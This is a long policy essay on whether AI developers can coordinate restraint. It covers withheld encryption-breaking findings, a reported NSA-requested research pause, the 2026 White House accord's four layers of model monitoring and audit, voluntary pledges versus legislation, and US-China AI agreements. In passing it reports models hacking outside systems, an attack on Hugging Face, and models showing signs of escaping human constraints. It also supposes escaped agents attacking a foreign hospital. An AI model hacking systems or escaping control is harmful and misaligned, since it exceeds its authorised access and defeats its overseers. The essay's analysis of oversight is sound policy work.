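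OpenAI and Anthropic gave up fairly little by withholding the findings. Both still got credit for a remarkable discovery, and neither had to delay a product. Publishing could also have hurt the company that did it, because its own systems and its customers' depended on the same kinds of encryption. In terms of the assurance game, a company that published would have gained little even if its rival continued to withhold the findings.

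### The reported pause

The companies may have gone further in private. Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic had held off since October, and both said Google's work had almost stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that all three had complied. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) recounts an earlier New York Times report that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause.

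If these reports are right, this is the closest the leading developers have come to a joint halt. Three rivals stopped the same line of research in the same autumn, and no law required them to. But the government arranged the pause, and each company could assume that the NSA had made the same request to the others, so none had to negotiate with its rivals or trust their intentions. The companies had also seen in June what could happen to one that resisted an informal request. The pause is good evidence that they will stop a narrow kind of research when an intelligence agency asks, but much weaker evidence that they would do so for each other.

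The NSA feared that China could steal the work, according to VandeHei. The agency also breaks codes, so it may want to learn of weaknesses before anyone else does. However, it publicly urged a faster switch to stronger encryption, which would make these weaknesses useless to its own codebreakers too.

The agency is now considering stricter rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies and let the NSA see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's Altman defended the government's role, calling encryption "a little bit of special case" because of the state's strong interest in it. His wording suggests he would not accept the same arrangement for AI research in general.

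#### The case against slowing the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports taking care over what to disclose but opposes slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so less research means less reason for trust. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If Americans stop looking, their adversaries may find the same weaknesses first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement, even though both had reportedly paused such research.

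Two companies made discoveries of this kind separately within months of each other, so others can probably make them too, which supports Goldwasser. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. A developer that repeated the discoveries after 90 days would do so by early March 2027 at the latest, before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching. It might need longer, because it would also have to choose to work on this problem and pay for the computing.

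The NSA's worry about theft is the best reply. If a foreign government is more likely to steal an attack than to discover it, each new American discovery could bring that government closer to breaking encryption. A pause would then reduce the danger from attacks nobody has found yet, but the companies would still need good security to protect the weaknesses they already know about until everyone has switched.

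The same source complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, about two-thirds of the estimated 90-day lead. That comparison exaggerates the sacrifice, because Anthropic stopped only one line of research. It may have lost two months in cryptography, but it continued to improve its general models and released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

### What a slowdown would lack

Several conditions made cooperation easier in these cases. The table compares them with a general slowdown in AI capabilities.

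| Condition | Tests in 2025 | Forum agreement | Withheld findings | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Two | Six at most | Two, or three for the pause | At least five American developers, and Chinese ones |
| Shared threat | Weak | Attackers and copying | Attacks on encryption that everyone uses | Companies disagree about how serious it is |
| Low commercial cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
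| Existing custom | Little | Sharing threat reports in cybersecurity | Responsible disclosure | None |
| A government to report to | Not needed | Optional | Yes | Partly |

OpenAI and Anthropic ran the 2025 tests with little established custom to follow and no government to report to, so modest cooperation doesn't require either. But only a few companies took part in each case, and none gave up much. A slowdown differs mainly in that more companies would have to give up more. As with the staged release of GPT-2, the more companies have to hold back, the more likely it is that one of them won't. And a company that broke its word on capabilities could gain customers immediately, whereas one that leaked an attack on encryption would mostly endanger itself.

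The threat from AI models is also harder to agree on. A cryptographer can show another expert that an attack works, but nobody can yet demonstrate in the same way that the next model will escape human control. Meta's chief executive openly opposed a coordinated slowdown in September.

Under the custom of responsible disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it and withholds the details until they have had time to do so. Project Glasswing applied a similar principle to software. So when Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in encryption, each already knew roughly what to do and could expect the other to know too. There is no comparable custom for when to slow a training run or for how long, though Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could be the start of one.

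The government condition could change fastest. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. An agency that already does this could ask every American developer to slow down at the same time. Responding to that request would be legally safer for each company than agreeing with its competitors to slow down. So far, the president has rejected calls to regulate the pace of AI.

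Secrecy about encryption also has a clear end point, which a general slowdown lacks. Replacements for the weak algorithms are ready, and the secrets will stop being dangerous once people have switched to them. Developers who slowed down to make AI safe would be waiting for a solution that nobody has found.

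## Voluntary pledges at the White House and whether they take the place of law

The US government has twice brought AI companies to the White House to make voluntary promises about safety, in 2023 under President Biden and on 29 September 2026 under President Trump. Such promises can lead to a law by showing legislators what companies are able to do, but they can also make a law look unnecessary. If companies sign partly to avoid regulation, their signatures are poor evidence that they would cooperate without the threat of regulation.

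### The 2023 commitments and who kept them

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images. They were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues, but nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them. In October 2023, Biden made some safety reporting compulsory by executive order. Trump later revoked the order, but the voluntary commitments remained in place.

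In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

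The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%, but half of them got most of these points automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images. The other eight averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

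These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. But the researchers gave credit generously. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides abuse.

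The study also can't show whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies, but the members are large developers that would probably have had more safety work to report even without the Forum or the pledge.

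Wang and colleagues concluded that future commitments should be precise, suit the kind of company that signs them, and come with evidence the public can check.

### What six companies signed in 2026

Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on social media on the evening of 29 September. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories were Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, did not sign the accord.

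According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
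3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They left open the possibility that the measures would become law, but committed to them regardless.

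The design has some merit, because executives would find it harder to ignore safety warnings if safety staff and auditors reported directly to independent directors. The 2023 commitments had nothing comparable. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

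#### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means a company risks only embarrassment if it breaks its word. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted that the accord had no stated consequences for failing to comply, and that companies could apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. A company that doesn't publish its audits might therefore be able to break its word without embarrassment.

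The accord sets no deadlines for the four layers and does not give an auditor, the government or another signatory the power to stop a release. A board can already order its own company to delay a model, but the accord does not specify when it should, and it leaves terms such as "robust internal controls" undefined. Judged by the 2025 study's three recommendations, the accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments because it concentrates on frontier models, but it is still vague and gives the public little to check.

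Trump promised to name someone to oversee the agreement, and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reported that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that by 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force may not be the promised overseer, because Trump had already promised an AI task force ten days before the agreement.

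Five of the six companies had also signed in 2023. Their average score in the compliance study was 71%, which is a reasonable first guess at how well they might document their compliance this time. OpenAI's November pilots with outside assessors are at least a start.

### Wider and weaker than the September plan

Seventeen days before the signing, the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed Amodei's call for slower development, but the accord included only part of his plan.

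| | Amodei's plan of 12 September | The accord of 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, with support from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind | The same four, with Google signing for DeepMind, plus Meta and Nvidia |
| Outside checks | Evaluators with access much like an employee's | An auditor or evaluator, with no level of access specified |
| Common standards | Developers in democratic countries agree on them | Companies meet regularly to develop them |
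| Pace of development | Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nothing |
| Law | Governments require embedded evaluators | Possible at some later time |
| Other countries | Agreements as far as governments can verify them | Nothing |

The accord was still a step forward for some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit evaluators, but now Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised some kind of outside assessment too. Even Zuckerberg told reporters that auditors would check the companies' controls and report to their boards.

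They were probably able to agree because the accord left out the pace of development. Trump said the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under that principle, no company's obligations depend on what its rivals do, so apart from the regular meetings, the accord is closer to six separate promises than to coordination.

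The accord also required little sacrifice. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before, which was probably a bigger sacrifice than anything in the accord. The six signatures are therefore very weak evidence that a joint slowdown is possible.

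### Do voluntary promises weaken support for regulation?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Stanford researchers Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz reported experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often push for environmental rules. Learning about companies' voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation, even when the programmes were fairly modest. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

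The last result is the most relevant to the accord, since Trump presented the heads of the best-known American developers standing together. But people may react differently to AI than to pollution, and an experiment can't show how long the effect would last if the news reported a series of hacking incidents.

*Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, reports six related experiments that suggest why support falls and how to prevent it. People were less supportive of a carbon tax when they were also offered a painless alternative, automatic enrolment in green energy plans. Support recovered when the researchers explained how little the alternative would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. If the same is true of AI, the accord's audits could protect support for a law by showing the limits of voluntary controls, but only if companies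 publish them.

A voluntary promise can be worth having even if it makes a law less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would reduce the risk of a disaster by 10 points and has a 40% chance of passing, for an expected reduction of 4 points. A promise that reduces the risk by 2 points until a law replaces it does more good than harm unless it lowers the chance of a law below 25%. If the promise reduces the risk by only half a point, it does net harm if the chance of a law falls below about 37%, so even a small effect on legislation can make a weak promise harmful.

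#### What happened in Washington

In this case the politicians' reluctance came first. On 14 September, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described divisions among legislators. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the companies' warnings as running into "political intransigence".

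The accord nevertheless gave opponents of regulation an argument against it. On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as though the problem were solved.

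The suspicion that companies signed to avoid a law is more plausible for some than for others. OpenAI had published its own proposal for a federal framework in June (examined provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan, 2026), and in September it was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Amodei continued to ask for binding federal rules after signing. The suspicion is more plausible for Meta and Nvidia, because their leaders had argued against new rules and the accord created none. Even a company that supports regulation may do so to get a milder law than it would otherwise face.

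There is also a reasonable case for keeping the rules voluntary for now. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety methods. Evaluators still disagree about how to measure dangerous behaviour, so a detailed law could lock in poor tests. But that argument supports flexible rules more than secret ones, because outsiders can't judge whether a voluntary system works if they aren't allowed to read its rules. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked Trump on 9 September to release the voluntary framework under which the government had been reviewing frontier models since the summer.

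### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical makers responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practices that every member of their trade association had to adopt. In the program's early years, the association did not require outside inspections or expel companies that ignored the code.

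Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. One explanation is that careless companies joined to share the good reputation of the careful ones. However, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found fewer accidents at participating plants, so the code had some benefit. Members seem to have done better where safety also served their own interests, since an explosion hurts the company that causes it, while pollution mostly hurts other people.

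Responsible Care did not prevent all legislation. Congress tightened the rules on air pollution and chemical accidents in 1990, but it did not overhaul the main law on toxic chemicals until 2016, forty years after passing it. It is hard to tell how much the industry's code contributed to that delay.

The nuclear industry's programme had much stronger backing. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US operator belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect and rate each plant, and chief executives see how their plants compare with their peers'. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. INPO keeps its ratings from the public, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can see its reports and can shut a plant down.

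Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how much its influence depended on that regulator. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left. Pressure from other operators became effective after the government showed it would act.

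Confidential audits can work if a regulator sees them and can respond. Like nuclear operators, AI companies fear that one accident will damage the whole industry. But an electricity company rarely loses customers because another one runs a reactor less carefully, whereas an AI company that takes more time over safety may lose customers within weeks. Self-regulation will therefore probably be harder to sustain in AI, even with an equally strong regulator.

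### From company policy to statute

Voluntary practice can also lead to legislation. Companies promised in Seoul to write safety policies, and in September 2025 California made such documents compulsory for the largest developers. The table shows the main rules and proposals as of early December 2026. The federal entries follow Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Rule | Status | What it asks of developers | What the government can do |
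|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with incidents reported within 72 hours | Seek fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
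| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; following the code is one way to comply | Evaluate models, restrict sales, and fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Proposed | Undergo evaluations, but with no binding federal safety standards | Block dangerous models |
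| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Proposed | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Admit government evaluators, and accept liability for models' unintended actions against others | Block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

SB 53 became law in California partly because it mostly required large developers to do what the leading ones already did. Anthropic endorsed it. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that several leading companies had fought. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and made it easier to sue them after a disaster.

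Laws made this way may require little of companies. California does not set the level of risk a developer may accept, so a company can comply by writing modest rules and following them. A company that promises more takes on more legal risk, which gives it a reason to keep its ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic does.

The EU's code of practice avoids part of this problem. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements in some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and remained subject to the law. By contrast, a company that refuses to sign the White House accord has no federal duty to meet the accord's aims by other means.

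### When a promise leads to a law

Comparing INPO with Responsible Care suggests that voluntary rules work better when a regulator can act if they fail. The White House accord has no such regulator, although the three federal proposals would create one in the Commerce Department.

Precise pledges are also easier to turn into law. California could make safety frameworks a legal duty because a court can establish whether a company published one and followed it. The 2023 promise to work "to proactively manage the risks of AI" would be much harder to write into a statute. Of the accord's four layers, the outside audit would be the easiest to convert, if Congress defined the auditor's independence and access. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is more precise than the audit.

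Companies that already follow a practice also have a commercial reason to want a law requiring it, since the law would place the same burden on their rivals. A burdensome step by one company can therefore help produce coordination even if no rival copies it voluntarily. But the incentive is strongest for measures that slow a company down, which rivals also have the most reason to oppose.

Finally, a promise is less likely to replace a law if politicians remain under pressure after it is signed. The accord did not end that pressure, since members of Congress were still making stricter proposals in December, but it did not produce a law either. It has no expiry date that would force Congress to decide whether self-policing had worked. The bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the next Congress will have to start again on any that have not passed.

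## Whether restraint by companies helps agreements between countries

A federal law would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. In his September essay, Amodei accepted that any slowdown by democracies on their own would therefore be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian regimes (quoted by Berkowitz). If they slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Amodei thought those projects would then run the risks American companies were trying to avoid, and that if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

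### How much delay the lead allows

Estimates of the lead vary widely. One of Reuters' sources on the pause in cryptography research mentioned estimates of only 90 days. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Anthropic has argued that the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightens its controls on chip exports and stops Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs.

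The table shows how long American developers could continue at a slower pace before Chinese developers caught up. It assumes that Chinese developers keep advancing as fast as American developers did before the slowdown.

| American lead | Complete stop | Half speed | Three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
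| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

The total delay is the same across each row. With a three-month lead, American developers lose three months of progress whether they stop for three months or work at three-quarter speed for a year. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, so a lead of three or even seven months is too short. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be just long enough, but using all of it would leave no margin for error.

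The calculation may be too pessimistic, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told a Senate committee that Chinese labs stay "right on our heels" partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If every month of American delay also slowed Chinese developers by half a month, a three-month lead would allow six months of delay. People who think distillation explains most of China's success therefore have less reason to worry about a slowdown, at least until Chinese developers have learned everything they can from existing American models.

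A lead is also hard to define. Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) points out that one country could have the best model while the other had more robots, factories or drones. Military advantage depends on whether one side can do something the other can't defend against, which a gap in test scores doesn't establish.

### Keep the lead, spend it or negotiate

David Sacks and other technology figures argued in September that slowing down would let adversaries without such safety concerns catch up. Leavy (2026) took the same side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei shares their fear of a Chinese lead, but thinks American companies can safely give up some of their current lead. The best argument for Sacks's position is that nobody knows exactly how large the American lead is. If American developers stopped for seven months but were only three months ahead, they would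 end up four months behind.

A bigger lead could give American developers time for safety work, but it could also prompt China to act quickly. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

Amodei also wants agreements with China, and ranks them from a ban on a few dangerous uses up to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he told CBS News the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. His ranking makes sense if we compare what each country would give up with what the other would need to see.

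| Agreement | What a country gives up | What the other side needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on helping to make biological weapons | Very little, since neither country wants terrorists to have them | Whether public models refuse, which anyone can test, and whether secret projects exist, which is much harder |
| Testing before release | Some time and secrecy | The tests and their results |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Some of its lead, or its chance to catch up | How developers use their models and computers internally |

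Another drawback of a speed limit for China is that it would stay behind if both countries slowed down equally. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade. A common ceiling on capabilities might appeal to China more, because its developers could reach it while the Americans waited there. For the same reason, Americans who want to keep the lead would prefer a speed limit.

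The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei relies too much on what the United States can do alone. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an international deal. The group recommends an immediate pause, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and wants the United States to try to slow China down if talks fail. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally", in a comment published with the July petition.

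A pause would be a stronger signal than the slowdown Amodei has in mind. If American companies slow down but promise never to do so enough for China to catch up, Chinese officials learn that the companies care about safety, but not that they would ever accept China as an equal. Amodei also wants the United States to keep "holding the line on export controls" while it negotiates. That may be sensible security policy, but Beijing could easily see the limited slowdown and the export controls together as a plan to stay ahead.

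### What Chinese companies and officials have done

Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments on safety policies, but none appeared on METR's list of companies that had published such a policy. Scott Singer reported in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had signed separate safety commitments in December 2024, promising, among other things, to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, much like the American policies.

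These steps suggest that written safety practices can spread to China. They are poor evidence that restraint spreads, because no American company had to delay a model to set the example, and requests for such commitments also came from Chinese regulators and at summits. Voluntary promises may also matter less in China because the government could order a slowdown. Since 2023, it has required companies to assess the security of public AI services before launch, although its rules have concentrated on content.

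Chinese reactions to American calls for restraint were mostly suspicious. After Anthropic's June proposal for a way to pause development, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an article from a research centre at Fudan University, noted that the company had reportedly filed for its stock market listing only days earlier. In September, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, attribute this partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. They think the position could change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

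China's official tone changed in November. On 3 November, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

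There is no good evidence that either step was a response to American restraint. Anthropic announced its training delay only on 30 November, so the planning agency could not have been responding to it. OpenAI's pauses and the September endorsements came early enough to have had some influence. But the warning about models escaping human constraints fits the American accidents better than the pauses. Chinese officials could learn from the attack on Hugging Face that such systems are dangerous without trusting any American company's motives.

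If that is what happened, American companies may influence China more by publishing details of what goes wrong than by delaying models. Beijing could dismiss a delay as a tactic, but Chinese researchers could try to reproduce a reported failure.

### A hotline, a declaration and an appeal

The US and China took their most concrete step together during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, when they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that both governments confirmed the agreement in nearly the same words, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence". They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China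 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital or power company, the Chinese government might mistake this for a deliberate attack by the US government. American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened and help stop the agents. The channel is useful even if the two countries distrust each other, and neither has to slow its AI development to use it. But the governments' short announcements did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one, so each government can decide for itself when to report.

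The agreement came 13 days after the leaders of four American developers endorsed slower progress. Their endorsement may have made the subject more urgent, but their restraint is unlikely to have produced the incident reporting channel. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials had already discussed sharing information about AI risks and early warnings of threats at meetings in New York before the summit. President Trump was meanwhile rejecting calls for regulation. At the summit, Xi was more cautious than Trump, saying that the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

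More governments took part in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the two that matter most, the United States and China, did not. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign either, but both had accepted outside audits in the White House accord six weeks earlier, so their absence is probably weak evidence about whether they would accept testing.

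Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The UN could at least bring in countries that have no frontier developers but would suffer from an accident. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that such countries should be central to setting standards for testing and reporting. Although a year is short for a treaty, it is long compared with the American lead. If the lead is three months, American developers would have to work at no less than three-quarters speed during the talks to avoid being overtaken.

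Governments could use the time to work out how to check an agreement. Leicht and Singer warn that verification science is new and that it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways of verifying them. The two countries could start this work before either agrees to slow down.

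### The nuclear reductions of 1991

The nuclear reductions of 1991 are a precedent for one rival answering another's unilateral step. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He did not make this conditional on a treaty, but he asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Boris Yeltsin took over Gorbachev's promises and extended them. Susan Koch tells the history in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012).

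Bush's offer worked partly because it didn't put his country at much risk. Many of the short-range weapons had lost their purpose when the Cold War ended in Europe, and both countries kept thousands of long-range warheads. The failed coup in Moscow that August also gave Bush an urgent reason to want Soviet weapons under secure control. Gorbachev had his own reasons to reduce the danger and expense. In terms of the earlier games, a leader lost little by being careful alone and both gained from joint restraint, so one public step was enough to start it.

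Each country could verify only part of what the other did. They could count each other's bombers and missile silos by satellite, and a 1987 treaty allowed inspections of missile sites. The START treaty, signed two months before Bush's speech, provided for more inspections of long-range missiles and bombers, but it took effect only in 1994. The 1991 promises had no inspection system of their own, and neither country could count small warheads in a bunker by satellite. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises on tactical weapons, but they had no reliable way to check.

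The closest equivalent of a bomber in AI is a large data centre, which satellites can see and whose electricity use is hard to hide. The work its computers do is more like the warheads. A limit on the number of chips at known sites would therefore be easier to check than a waiting period, which depends on how a developer uses a particular model. Embedded evaluators can observe that use at Anthropic, but China would be much less likely to trust an American evaluator's report or to admit American evaluators to its own laboratories.

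The precedent also involved presidents, who controlled the weapons they gave up. Amodei can delay Anthropic's next model, but he can't promise that OpenAI, Meta or the Pentagon will wait. Even a Chinese official who fully believed him would have to plan for the other American developers, and for a president who has said he will never stifle the technology's growth.

An American government that wanted to repeat Bush's approach could begin with a measure worth taking even if China did nothing, such as requiring developers to protect their models from theft and to report any that escape. It could then invite China to do the same and exchange reports through the incident channel. A slowdown would be a much harder first step because the United States would start losing its lead immediately, whereas Bush could wait for Gorbachev's answer without falling behind.
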